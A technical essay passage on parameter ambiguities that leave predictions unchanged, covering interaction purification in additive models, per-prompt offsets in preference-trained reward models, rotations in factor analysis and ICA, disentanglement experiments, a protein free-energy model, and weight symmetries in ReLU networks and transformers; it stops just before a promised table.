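Penalising the sum of squared parameters, a common practice in model fitting, also picks out one set of parameters, but it usually changes the predictions. Suppose a model predicts a + b, and the correct value is 5. Minimising (a + b − 5)² + 0.5(a² + b²) gives a = b = 2, which lowers the prediction to 4. Fixing the gauge by requiring a = b gives a = b = 2.5 and leaves the prediction at 5.

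### Centring curves and purifying interactions

In a generalized additive model, raising any curve and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. The usual remedy is to centre each curve by subtracting its average over the data and adding that average to the constant. In a medical risk model, the centred age curve shows how each age's contribution compares with the average contribution across patients.

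Centring suits a risk model because readers care about how risk differs between ages. In mechanics, centring could produce a false statement. If the velocities in a recording average 2, centring the drag force −0.5v gives −0.5v + 1, which implies that drag pushes a body at rest.

Models often include interactions as well:

F(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

The last term can absorb the two curves entirely, as an unrestricted force network can absorb a potential. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows how misleading the result can be. In the two-drug example, let F be 1 if the patient bleeds and 0 otherwise. One decomposition gives each drug an effect of 0 and adds 1 for patients who take both. Another gives each drug an effect of 1 and subtracts 1 for patients who take at least one. The predictions are identical,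 but each drug looks harmless on its own in the first decomposition, while in the second each looks dangerous and their interaction looks protective.

Lengerich and colleagues remove the ambiguity by giving the interaction only what the separate curves cannot express. Their rule requires every row and column of the interaction table to average zero, weighted by how common each combination is. The procedure, which they call purification, moves any nonzero average into the corresponding curve. If all four combinations are equally common, it works as follows for the first decomposition, with rows for drug 1 (not taken, taken) and columns for drug 2:

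1. The interaction table is [0, 0; 0, 1], and its row averages are 0 and 0.5. Moving them to the curve for drug 1 leaves [0, 0; −0.5, 0.5].
2. The column averages are now −0.25 and 0.25. Moving them to the curve for drug 2 leaves [0.25, −0.25; −0.25, 0.25].
3. Centring the two curves gives each drug −0.25 if not taken and 0.25 if taken, with a constant of 0.25.

Starting from the second decomposition gives the same result. With unequal weights, the procedure may need several rounds, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount still to move shrinks at least as fast as if it halved each round.

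A drug's average effect depends on who the patients are. In the purified model above, taking drug 1 raises the risk by 0.5 because half of the patients take drug 2. If only 10% took each drug, independently of the other, the same calculation would give 0.1, even though the prediction for any given patient would not change. Both numbers are correct averages for their own populations, but neither is the drug's effect on a particular patient.

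Real models show the same sensitivity. Lengerich and colleagues trained an additive model with interactions to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The strength of the main effects varied considerably with the distribution used for purification, which matters when auditing the system for bias. In a model of hospital deaths, the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, also changed with the distribution. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean before purification, but not afterwards.

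Lengerich and colleagues consider weighting purification by the true distribution of the data correct. This is sensible for describing the population that supplied the data, but a hospital with different patients would need its own weights. Purification also can't separate inputs that never vary independently, because its result is then not unique.

Whether two variables interact can depend on the scale of the outcome. Suppose the risk of a side effect is 1% with neither of two drugs, 2% with either one and 4% with both. Adding the separate increases to the baseline gives 3%, so there is an interaction of one percentage point. But each drug doubles the risk whether or not the patient takes the other, so there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale. Lengerich and colleagues find the same when they compare a product x₁x₂ with its logarithm. Purification gives a unique answer only after someone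 has chosen a population and a scale.

### Scores learned from preferences

Developers of language models often train a second network, a reward model, to give a score r(x, y) to a response y to a prompt x. The training data usually consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The standard Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that y₁ beats y₂ as

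P = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Now add to every score an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt. The difference in the exponent becomes

[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss. Scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance of winning, as do scores of 102 and 101. Each prompt therefore has one free constant, just as each position does in a DNA model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

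The offset doesn't affect which response to a given prompt scores highest. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that it also doesn't affect the ideal result of training a language model on the scores, if a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x)e^(r(x, y)/β), where π₀ is the original model and β is the strength of the penalty. The offset multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

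Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt can change comparisons between prompts. Suppose the responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, and the responses to another score 2 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses as training data takes one from each prompt. If 4 is added to both scores for the second prompt, they become 6 and 4, and the developer keeps both of that prompt's responses instead. Adding a constant can also change which responses pass a fixed threshold.

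*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) turns this contrast into a general test. An ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all reward functions that fit the data equally well give the same result in that use. Changing the use can therefore make a harmless ambiguity serious. For example, suppose an action leads to two outcomes with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 2, so data that reveal only the average can't distinguish them. In a new environment where the first outcome has a 90% probability, the averages are 1 and 0.2.

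The offset c(x) can be an unknown fact. If people rate all responses on a common scale, some prompts receive better responses than others. Ratings would reveal this, and so would comparisons between responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid. Each such comparison provides information about c(x₁) − c(x₂). With enough comparisons to connect all the prompts, the only unknown left would be one constant for the whole scale, which affects no comparison. This assumes that people can sensibly judge whether a poem is better than a proof. If their judgments depend on the instructions they receive, the offset is partly a matter of convention.

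Preference data can determine the unit of the scale because people are inconsistent. Doubling two responses' scores from 2 and 1 to 4 and 2 raises the predicted chance that the first wins from 73% to 88%, which repeated comparisons would contradict. If a person always chose the same response, the data would reveal only the order of the two. Skalse and colleagues find noisy comparisons more informative than noiseless ones, if the noise has exactly the assumed form. Random motion removed a similar ambiguity from the energy function of a particle in a liquid.

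### Do the arbitrary offsets contain information?

In practice, the per-prompt offsets of trained reward models are partly predictable from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts from each of five language models. They tried to predict each prompt's average score from a numerical summary of its text. For one reward model trained on preferences, a linear formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation in these averages on new prompts, depending on the language model.

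They suggest that training on many prompts with few responses each may push a reward model towards a single scale, and that refusals to answer may receive low scores for every prompt, but they call this speculation. Predictability also doesn't show that the offsets are right, since a wrong offset that varied regularly with the prompt would be just as predictable. Their application, sending each prompt to the most suitable language model, avoids the problem because it compares scores for the same prompt.

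In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) compare the offsets with human judgments. They took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With each of six reward models, they kept the 30% of responses that the model scored highest. These responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then centred the scores by subtracting the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt the same but lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop occurred with a model trained only on pairwise preferences, whose training objective doesn't determine the offsets.

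So centring, which loses nothing in a DNA model, discarded useful information here. That information must have come from something other than the preference objective, such as the language model the developers started from, and another reward model may not contain it.

Ratings supply it more reliably. If r̄ and h̄ are the average score and average human rating for one prompt, the mean squared error of the scores splits into

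(spread of the errors within the prompt) + (r̄ − h̄)².

An offset changes only the second term. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with the correct averages h̄, with averages shuffled between prompts, and without the second term. For the larger of two model sizes, responses selected with the correct averages were rated 0.11 points higher than those selected with shuffled averages and 0.12 points higher than those selected without the term. Yet the model trained without the term ranked responses to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so a benchmark that tests only such rankings would have scored it higher even though it was worse for selecting data.

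The opposite mistake is to use a score's overall agreement with human ratings or other reference labels to judge how well it ranks responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked a language model to score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the top-scoring response achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would, partly because the judge gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of comparisons. In a separate test with pairs of responses, asking the judge directly which was better raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

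## Latent factors that can be rotated or distorted

People can compare a reward model's scores with their own ratings, but nobody directly observes the latent variables that other models use to explain data. These variables can change by more than an offset without changing the model's predictions. In linear models a rotation can mix them, and in nonlinear models almost any smooth distortion can.

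### Rotated factors

Factor analysis explains many observed quantities, such as scores on different tests, by a few hidden factors:

x = Λz + noise.

Here x lists the scores, z lists the factors, and the matrix Λ contains the loadings, which describe how strongly each factor affects each score. The factors are usually assumed to be independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

Let R be a rotation matrix, so that RRᵀ is the identity. Then Λz = (ΛR)(Rᵀz), which describes the same scores with new loadings ΛR and new factors Rᵀz. The new factors are still independent and Gaussian, because the probability density of z depends only on its length, and a rotation doesn't change lengths. The covariance of the scores also stays the same, since (ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ.

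Take a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, ignore the noise, and let Λ = diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A rotation by 45 degrees gives

ΛR = [1.41, −1.41; 0.71, 0.71].

The variances are 1.41² + 1.41² = 4 and 0.71² + 0.71² = 1, and the two products in the covariance cancel.

| | Loadings Λ | Loadings ΛR |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of factor 1 on (vocabulary, arithmetic) | (2, 0) | (1.41, 0.71) |
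| Effect of factor 2 | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0.71) |
| Covariance of the scores | diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) |
| Factors of a person with scores (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

With Λ, a psychologist might call the factors verbal and numerical ability. With ΛR, the first factor looks like general ability, and the second raises arithmetic scores and lowers vocabulary scores. Testing more people wouldn't settle which description is right, but the two can imply different effects from the same intervention. If a course raised only factor 1, vocabulary scores alone would improve under Λ, but both scores would improve under ΛR.

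*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the ambiguity by counting. Ten tests have 55 variances and covariances, but a model with ten factors has 100 loadings. This leaves 45 degrees of freedom undetermined, which correspond to the angles of a rotation in ten dimensions.

Even a single factor, which cannot be rotated, has no fixed scale. In an example from Wadayama, a hidden variable H with variance σ² produces two observed variables, Y₁ = aH and Y₂ = bH. Setting a = 2, b = 1, σ² = 1 gives the same data as setting a = 1, b = 0.5, σ² = 4. Fixing σ² = 1 is gauge fixing, since it only chooses a unit for H. The sign is still undetermined, because the loadings (2, 1) and (−2, −1) fit equally well. The rank test for the Fisher matrix would not detect this sign ambiguity, because it only considers small changes.

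### Independent factors that are not Gaussian

Independent component analysis (ICA) removes the rotational ambiguity by assuming that the factors are independent but not Gaussian. Its basic form also assumes that there is no noise and that there are as many factors as observed quantities.

Suppose both factors in the example are uniformly distributed between −1.73 and 1.73, so each has variance 1. With loadings Λ, the scores fill a rectangle, and vocabulary never exceeds 3.46. With loadings ΛR, they fill a rhombus whose tips reach 4.90. Both clouds of points have the covariance diag(4, 1), but a scatter plot would distinguish them. Rotating the rectangle's factors would leave them uncorrelated but not independent, because the first could reach its maximum of 2.45 only when the second was zero.

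For two factors with smooth densities, a short argument shows that only Gaussian factors allow a rotation. Let g₁ and g₂ be the logarithms of the densities of the true factors s₁ and s₂, and rotate the factors by an angle θ. If the rotated factors are independent too, the logarithm of their joint density is a function of one plus a function of the other, so its mixed second derivative is zero. In terms of the true factors, this means

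sin θ cos θ [g₁″(s₁) − g₂″(s₂)] = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

Either θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or flips their signs, or g₁″(s₁) = g₂″(s₂) everywhere. As with the spring and the drag, the two sides depend on different variables, so they can be equal everywhere only if both are constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, which makes the factor Gaussian. Any other rotation therefore requires both factors, not just one, to be Gaussian.

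Hyvärinen and colleagues prove the result for any number of factors, and Darmois and Skitovich proved a theorem in the 1950s that covers less smooth distributions. The order, signs and scales of the factors remain undetermined.

Assumptions about causes can fix the order too. Suppose that x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = bx₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent, non-Gaussian disturbances. Multiplying the data by the matrix [1, 0; −b, 1] gives the disturbances. Swapping the matrix's rows would put a zero on the diagonal, where the model requires ones, so only one order is possible. We can then infer from the data that x₁ affects x₂ and not the reverse. If the variables were Gaussian, both directions would fit equally well.

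Data can also contradict linear ICA, because most dependent quantities are not linear mixtures of independent factors. If the recovered factors still depend on each other, the model is wrong. If the factors are close to Gaussian, the rotation angle is identifiable but takes a lot of data to estimate.

### Nonlinear mixing

An image depends nonlinearly on the positions, sizes and colours of the objects in it. Nonlinear ICA therefore models the data as x = f(s), where s are the independent sources and the unknown function f replaces the mixing matrix of linear ICA. Darmois showed by construction in 1952 that independence then does almost nothing to determine the sources. Hyvärinen and Pajunen slightly generalised his construction in 1999.

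The construction has three premises. The observations are separate random draws from one distribution with a density, f may be any smooth invertible function, and the factors only have to be independent. For people's heights and weights, it works as follows:

1. Replace each person's height with its percentile, z₁. This number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100.
2. Replace the weight with its percentile among people of the same height, z₂. At every height, a tenth of the people fall into the lowest tenth, and so on. The distribution of z₂ is therefore the same at every height, which makes z₂ independent of z₁.
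3. Reverse the calculation. z₁ gives the height, and the height and z₂ together give the weight. Height and weight are thus an invertible function of two independent factors.
4. Stretch each factor separately to give it any distribution. Assuming that the factors are non-Gaussian, or even knowing their exact distributions, doesn't rule the solution out.
5. Start again from weight, or from any other smooth combination of height and weight that can serve as a coordinate. Each choice gives another pair of independent factors.

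Suppose height and weight are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.6, and a person of average weight is one standard deviation taller than average. If height is the first factor, this person is at the 84th percentile for height and the 23rd for weight given height. If weight is the first factor, the same person is at the 50th percentile for weight and the 89th for height given weight. Both pairs of factors reproduce the whole population exactly.

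With more variables, the procedure ranks each variable's value among cases with the same values for all earlier variables. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) uses this recursive version, which produces independent uniform factors in any number of dimensions. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, because any observed variable could then count as an independent component. Finding independent factors is therefore no evidence for a nonlinear model, although it is evidence for a linear one.

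A similar procedure can distort a correct pair of factors. It converts each factor's percentile to the corresponding value of a standard Gaussian, rotates the two values by 45 degrees, and converts them back. For example, percentiles of 84 and 50 become the values 1 and 0, which rotate to 0.71 and 0.71 and convert back to percentiles of 76 and 76. The new factors are independent and have the same distributions as before, but each depends on both of the old ones.

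### The disentanglement experiments

In the late 2010s, many researchers tried to learn meaningful factors from unlabeled images. They called a representation disentangled if changing one true factor, such as an object's size, changed only one of the learned numbers. Most methods used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder network reconstructs the image from them. Training also pushes these numbers towards independent Gaussian distributions.

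Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement cannot work for arbitrary data. For any two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the factors' distribution while mixing every factor into every other. The percentile rotation above is one such map. The original and mixed factors produce the same images if the decoder changes to match, so a method trained only on images cannot distinguish them. The representation it learns is therefore entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets of factors.

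The team also trained more than 12,000 models, one for each combination of six methods, six strengths of the penalty that encourages disentanglement, seven sets of images and 50 random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the initial weights. Because they knew the factors behind each image, they could score every model with six measures of disentanglement.

The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the remaining 41%. A run with a good seed and a poor penalty strength often beat a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. Tuning on other data hardly helped. When settings were chosen with a random measure on one set of images and then tested with a different measure on another set, they did at least as well as a randomly selected model in only 54.9% of trials.

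Locatello and colleagues found that the better runs did not clearly stand out in measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, which suggests that the low-scoring runs had not simply trained badly. In an extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they added an eighth set of images and again found that seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the method.

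The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it doesn't show that every attempt must fail. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that lets some methods recover the true factors. A researcher who relies on such a method needs a reason to believe that the data has that structure.

### Data from several conditions

Darmois's construction treats all observations as draws from one distribution. The factors can become identifiable again if the researcher also records an auxiliary variable that changes their distribution, such as the time, country or patient.

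This helps even with Gaussian factors. Suppose the two tests have loadings Λ = diag(2, 1), and factor 1 has a variance of 4 instead of 1 in a second school. The covariance there is diag(16, 1), which the rotated loadings ΛR cannot produce with independent factors. They give uncorrelated scores only if both factors have the same variance, and then vocabulary has four times the variance of arithmetic, not 16 times. If both variances had quadrupled, the covariance would be diag(16, 4), and the rotation would remain possible. So the conditions must change the factor variances by different proportions.

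For nonlinear mixing, Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch a proof in which the logarithm of the density of factor i in condition τ is, apart from a constant,

bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵢ(τ) qᵢ(sᵢ).

The functions bᵢ and qᵢ are the same in every condition, and only the weight λᵢ changes. For example, if the conditions change only the variance of a Gaussian factor, then qᵢ = sᵢ².

1. The log density of the data is the sum of these terms and a term for how much f stretches or compresses space at each point.
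2. Since f is the same in every condition, subtracting the log density in condition 0 removes the stretching term and every bᵢ. What remains is a weighted sum of the qᵢ(sᵢ), with weights λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(0).
3. Any other model that fits all the conditions must give the same differences. With more conditions than factors, and enough variety among them, one can solve these equations. They show that the other model's q functions are linear combinations of the true ones.
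4. Linear ICA then removes the remaining matrix, if the factors are also independent when all the conditions are pooled.

In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues published a more general theorem that does not need the assumption about pooled data. These results determine the factors up to their order and a separate function of each one. In the example with changing variances, the data determine sᵢ² but not the sign of sᵢ.

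The order of observations in time can also help identify the factors. If the factors are independent of each other at every time lag, each past value adds a constraint. Hyvärinen and Morioka proved in 2017 that factors are identifiable if they depend strongly enough on their own past values and their distributions are far enough from Gaussian. The only ambiguities left are the order in which the factors are listed and a stretching or reversal of each one.

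A researcher can check whether the data differ between conditions, but checking that f stays the same is harder. If the second school marks its vocabulary test more generously at the top, the scores spread out although the pupils' abilities don't. In the linear Gaussian model, a researcher can't detect this change in f from two schools' data, because one set of loadings with independent factors can fit any two covariance matrices. Adding a third school makes the change detectable, because one set of loadings usually can't fit all three matrices.

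### Intervening on a factor

An experimenter may be able to change one factor directly. Suppose that a course raises the variance of factor 1 from 1 to 4 and affects nothing else. The covariance of the scores then changes by 3λλᵀ, where λ is the column of loadings for factor 1. For the two models, the change is

[12, 0; 0, 0] with Λ, and [6, 3; 3, 1.5] with ΛR.

The change therefore determines the column, up to its sign if the original variance is set to 1 by convention. With three Gaussian factors, one such intervention determines one column, but the other two factors can still rotate into each other. In general, n factors require n − 1 interventions on different factors.

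The crucial assumption is that the course acts on a single factor, and the scores can only partly test this. If the course changed the variances of both factors separately, the matrix above would have a nonzero determinant, exposing the error. But if the course raised each pupil's two abilities by the same random amount, with variance 1, then under Λ the change would be [4, 2; 2, 1], whose determinant is zero. An analyst who believed that the course acted on one factor would conclude that this factor affects vocabulary twice as much as arithmetic, as the first factor of the rotated model does. Avoiding this mistake requires knowing what the course does.

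Interventions can also supply the different conditions that the nonlinear theorem needs. For two observed variables, Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a method that recovers the two hidden disturbances from data collected under such conditions, then tests which variables depend on which disturbances. The effect depends on both disturbances and the cause on only one, so the tests show which variable is the cause.

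Changing an observed variable directly is less informative. If a teacher sets everyone's vocabulary score to 10, the arithmetic scores stay the same whichever loadings are correct. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues more generally that different internal mechanisms can agree on the outcome of every intervention on observed variables. Its argument is conceptual and includes no experiments, but it holds in the simple case of these two tests.

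### Restricting the decoder

Researchers who cannot collect new data can instead restrict the function f, but not too strongly. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if f must preserve all small distances and angles, it can only be a rotation or reflection plus a constant, which excludes every nonlinear model.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proposes a weaker condition, under which small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions but may move it by different distances. For two factors, let a₁ and a₂ be the directions in which they move the data, with lengths ‖a₁‖ and ‖a₂‖, and let A be the matrix with these columns. The quantity

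log(‖a₁‖ ‖a₂‖ / |det A|)

is zero if the directions are perpendicular and positive otherwise. For Λ it is log(2 × 1 / 2) = 0. For ΛR both lengths are 1.58 and the determinant is 2, so it is log(2.5 / 2) = 0.22.

The paper proves that if the true f satisfies the condition and some further assumptions, the average of this quantity is positive for large classes of false solutions, including Darmois's construction and the percentile rotation. This rules out the best-known counterexamples but doesn't prove that only the true factors remain. *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* extends the argument against Darmois's construction to data with more observed variables than factors.

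The condition can also select the wrong model. It selects Λ even if general ability affects both tests, as in ΛR. Gaussian scores cannot reveal this error, because every covariance matrix has perpendicular loadings that reproduce it. If the loadings were diag(2, 2), every rotation would keep them perpendicular, so the condition could not select one of them.

Other restrictions limit how many observed variables each factor can affect, or require f to be piecewise linear, and Hyvärinen and colleagues cite identifiability results for both. Limiting how many variables each factor can affect would also favour Λ, which contains two zeros, over ΛR, which contains none. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features inside neural networks, rely on a different kind of sparsity, in which only a few features are active at once. A poor fit can count against any of these restrictions, but a good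 fit doesn't show that the restriction is true.

### A free-energy landscape with no fixed width

A protein in water keeps changing shape, and its free energy G describes how strongly it favours each shape. Briand and Grubmüller (2026), in *Scalable Non-Parametric Bayesian Inference of Free Energy Landscapes and Emission Functions*, infer G from a recorded signal y, such as the amount of laser light that passes a trapped protein. They describe the shape by a single hidden coordinate x and assume

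dx = −(D/kT) G′(x) dt + √(2D) dW,  y = f(x) + noise.

The diffusion coefficient D sets how fast x moves, kT is the thermal energy, and dW stands for random kicks from the water. The method has to find both G and the emission function f, which turns the hidden coordinate into the signal.

Two peaks in a histogram of the signal could come from a landscape with two wells and a straight f, or from a flat landscape and a curved f that is nearly level at two heights. The order of the readings, which the histogram discards, helps to separate these cases. Over a short time dt, random kicks change the signal by about f′(x)√(2D dt), so the size of its jitter depends on the slope of f.

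But the jitter depends only on the product of f′ and √D. Stretching the hidden coordinate by a factor α makes f shallower, and a larger D compensates. Let x′ = αx, and replace the model's parts by

D′ = α²D,  G′ₙₑw(x′) = G′(x)/α,  fₙₑw(x′) = f(x).

In the middle equation, the stretched landscape has the same heights but gentler slopes. The systematic part of the motion becomes −(α²D/kT) × G′(x)/α = −α(D/kT)G′(x), and the random part becomes √(2α²D) = α√(2D). Both parts are α times their original size, so the new coordinate follows the stretched path and the signal is unchanged. For example, two wells 3 units apart with D = 1 give the same data as two wells 6 units apart with D = 4.

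Briand and Grubmüller therefore fix D. They first let it vary in a short trial run, then choose a value at which the hidden path fills the interval from −5 to 5. This choice is gauge fixing because their coordinate x has no physical unit. If x were a distance in nanometres, D would be a physical property of the protein.

Reflecting the coordinate also leaves the signal unchanged. A weak preference for one orientation removes this ambiguity, either by placing most of the probability on one side or by placing the maximum of f there. Placing most of the probability on one side can make the wells on that side slightly too deep when both sides are almost equally likely.

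Assuming that D is the same everywhere has a larger effect on how to read the landscape. In one dimension, uneven stretching can turn a D that varies with position into a constant one, but it also changes the height of a barrier because it spreads the same probability over a longer or shorter distance. If a new coordinate stretches the region around the barrier twice as much as the wells, the barrier rises by kT log 2, or about 0.69 kT, and D becomes four times as large there, but the predicted signal stays the same.

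For the protein bovine serum albumin, Briand and Grubmüller found a barrier of 4.03 kT, with a 95% credible interval from 3.58 to 4.68. That interval is for a coordinate along which the diffusion coefficient D is constant. A barrier computed along another coordinate could fall outside the interval and still describe the same protein motion.

They tested the method on simulated recordings with known landscapes, supplying the true D, and recovered both G and f quite accurately. They also applied it to the El Niño climate cycle, using monthly differences in air pressure between Tahiti and Darwin from 1866 to 2025. The inferred coordinate had a rank correlation of −0.865 with an index of sea surface temperature that the method had not used. Rank correlation suits this comparison because stretching the coordinate leaves the correlation unchanged, and reflecting the coordinate changes only the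 correlation's sign. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since air pressure and sea temperature both vary as part of the same cycle.

The climate data also contradicted one of the model's assumptions. Pressure differences 14 to 25 months apart were negatively correlated, which suggests an oscillation, but a model of this form cannot produce negative correlations over time, whatever the choice of G, f and D.

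## Weights that can change without changing the output

We can often reorder, rescale or rotate a neural network's weights without changing its output, much as stretching the hidden coordinate in the protein model left the signal unchanged. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in network weights to these symmetries. This gauge freedom limits what we can conclude from individual weights and activations.

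### Reordering and rescaling neurons

A simple network with one hidden layer computes

h = σ(W₁x + b₁),  y = W₂h + b₂.

The function σ acts on each entry separately, and each entry of h is a hidden neuron. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. The replacement

W₁ → PW₁,  b₁ → Pb₁,  W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

moves every neuron to a new place along with its incoming and outgoing weights. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the reason that y stays the same: reordering before or after σ makes no difference, so σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), and then PᵀP cancels. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings.

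Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's input weights w and bias b by c and dividing its output weights a by c therefore changes nothing:

(a/c) ReLU(cw·x + cb) = a ReLU(w·x + b).

A neuron with input weights (1, −2), bias 1 and output weight 6 computes ReLU(3 − 2 + 1) = 2 for the input (3, 1) and contributes 12 to the output. Multiplying the input weights and bias by c = 3 and dividing the output weight by 3 gives input weights (3, −6), bias 3 and output weight 2. The neuron now computes 6 and still contributes 12. A negative c would not work, because ReLU would then return 0 for every input that previously gave a positive value.

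*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free scale per hidden neuron in addition to the reorderings. Smoother activation functions lack this scaling freedom. For example, doubling the input to GELU, a common alternative to ReLU, from 1 to 2 more than doubles the output, from 0.84 to 1.95.

*Interfaces and Modules* distinguishes these universal symmetries, which hold for every setting of the weights, from accidental ones. If a ReLU neuron happens to be zero on every input, for example, its output weights can take any value.

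### Attention heads

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector x. Their attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query W_Q xᵢ for token i and a key W_K xⱼ for token j, and apart from a constant factor their dot product is the score

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K xⱼ.

The softmax function converts token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values W_V xⱼ with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O.

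Let A be any invertible matrix, and replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by A⁻ᵀW_K, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. Every score stays the same, because

(AW_Q)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀW_K) = W_Qᵀ AᵀA⁻ᵀ W_K = W_QᵀW_K.

For instance, a query of (1, 2) and a key of (3, 1) have a score of 5. With A = diag(10, 0.1), the query becomes (10, 0.2) and the key becomes (0.3, 10), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5.

The value weights can change in a similar way. Averaging is linear, so multiplying every value by an invertible matrix B also multiplies their average by B. Replacing W_V by BW_V and W_O by W_OB⁻¹ therefore leaves the product W_OW_V and the head's output unchanged.

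*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) builds on a theorem that these changes and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of a plain attention layer. The theorem requires all four matrices of each head to have full rank and no two heads to share a product W_QᵀW_K. Almost all weights meet these conditions. The theorem needs such conditions because, for example, a head with W_V = 0 outputs zero whatever its queries and keys are. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for a model with many layers.

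### Position encodings and normalisation

Attention scores ignore word order unless the model adds information about position. The original transformer adds a fixed vector for each position to x before the head sees it, which leaves the freedom in A intact. Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It divides the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed as the position changes, so the score becomes

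sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ R (W_K xⱼ),

where the rotation R depends on the distance between the tokens. A general A no longer cancels, because R stands in the way. Tran and colleagues prove that only one rotation and one scaling per pair remain. In a head with 128 entries, this reduces the free numbers in A from 128² = 16,384 to 128. RoPE doesn't touch the values, so B can still be any invertible matrix. If several heads share the same values, as in many recent models, *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that they must also share the same change.

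A larger freedom runs through the whole network. Each layer of a transformer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Layers usually normalise the vector before reading it. The simplest method, RMSNorm, divides x by the root mean square of its entries. A rotation G preserves that number, so

RMSNorm(Gx) = G RMSNorm(x).

We can therefore rotate the entire residual stream without changing the output if every matrix that reads from it undoes the rotation (W → WGᵀ) and every matrix that writes to it applies the rotation (W → GW). *ARO* (2026) stresses that this exact symmetry requires rotating all the matrices that touch the stream together, so we can't rotate one layer alone.

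In practice, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) keeps these gains as separate parameters, so the coordinates can only change order and sign. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) multiplies the gains into the next weight matrix, which again allows any rotation. Both versions compute the same function, so the apparent freedom to change the weights depends partly on how the network is parameterized.

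LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the average of the entries before rescaling them. It turns (3, 1) into (1, −1). Flipping the sign of the second entry gives (3, −1), which LayerNorm also turns into (1, −1). If sign flips were a symmetry, the result would be (1, 1). *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* found in experiments that GPT-2, an early language model with LayerNorm, tolerated reordered coordinates but not independent sign flips. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) splits LayerNorm into a centring step and RMSNorm and moves the centring into neighbouring matrices. The residual stream can then be rotated without changing the output.

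### Which readings depend on an arbitrary choice

The table sorts some quantities that a researcher might want to interpret.

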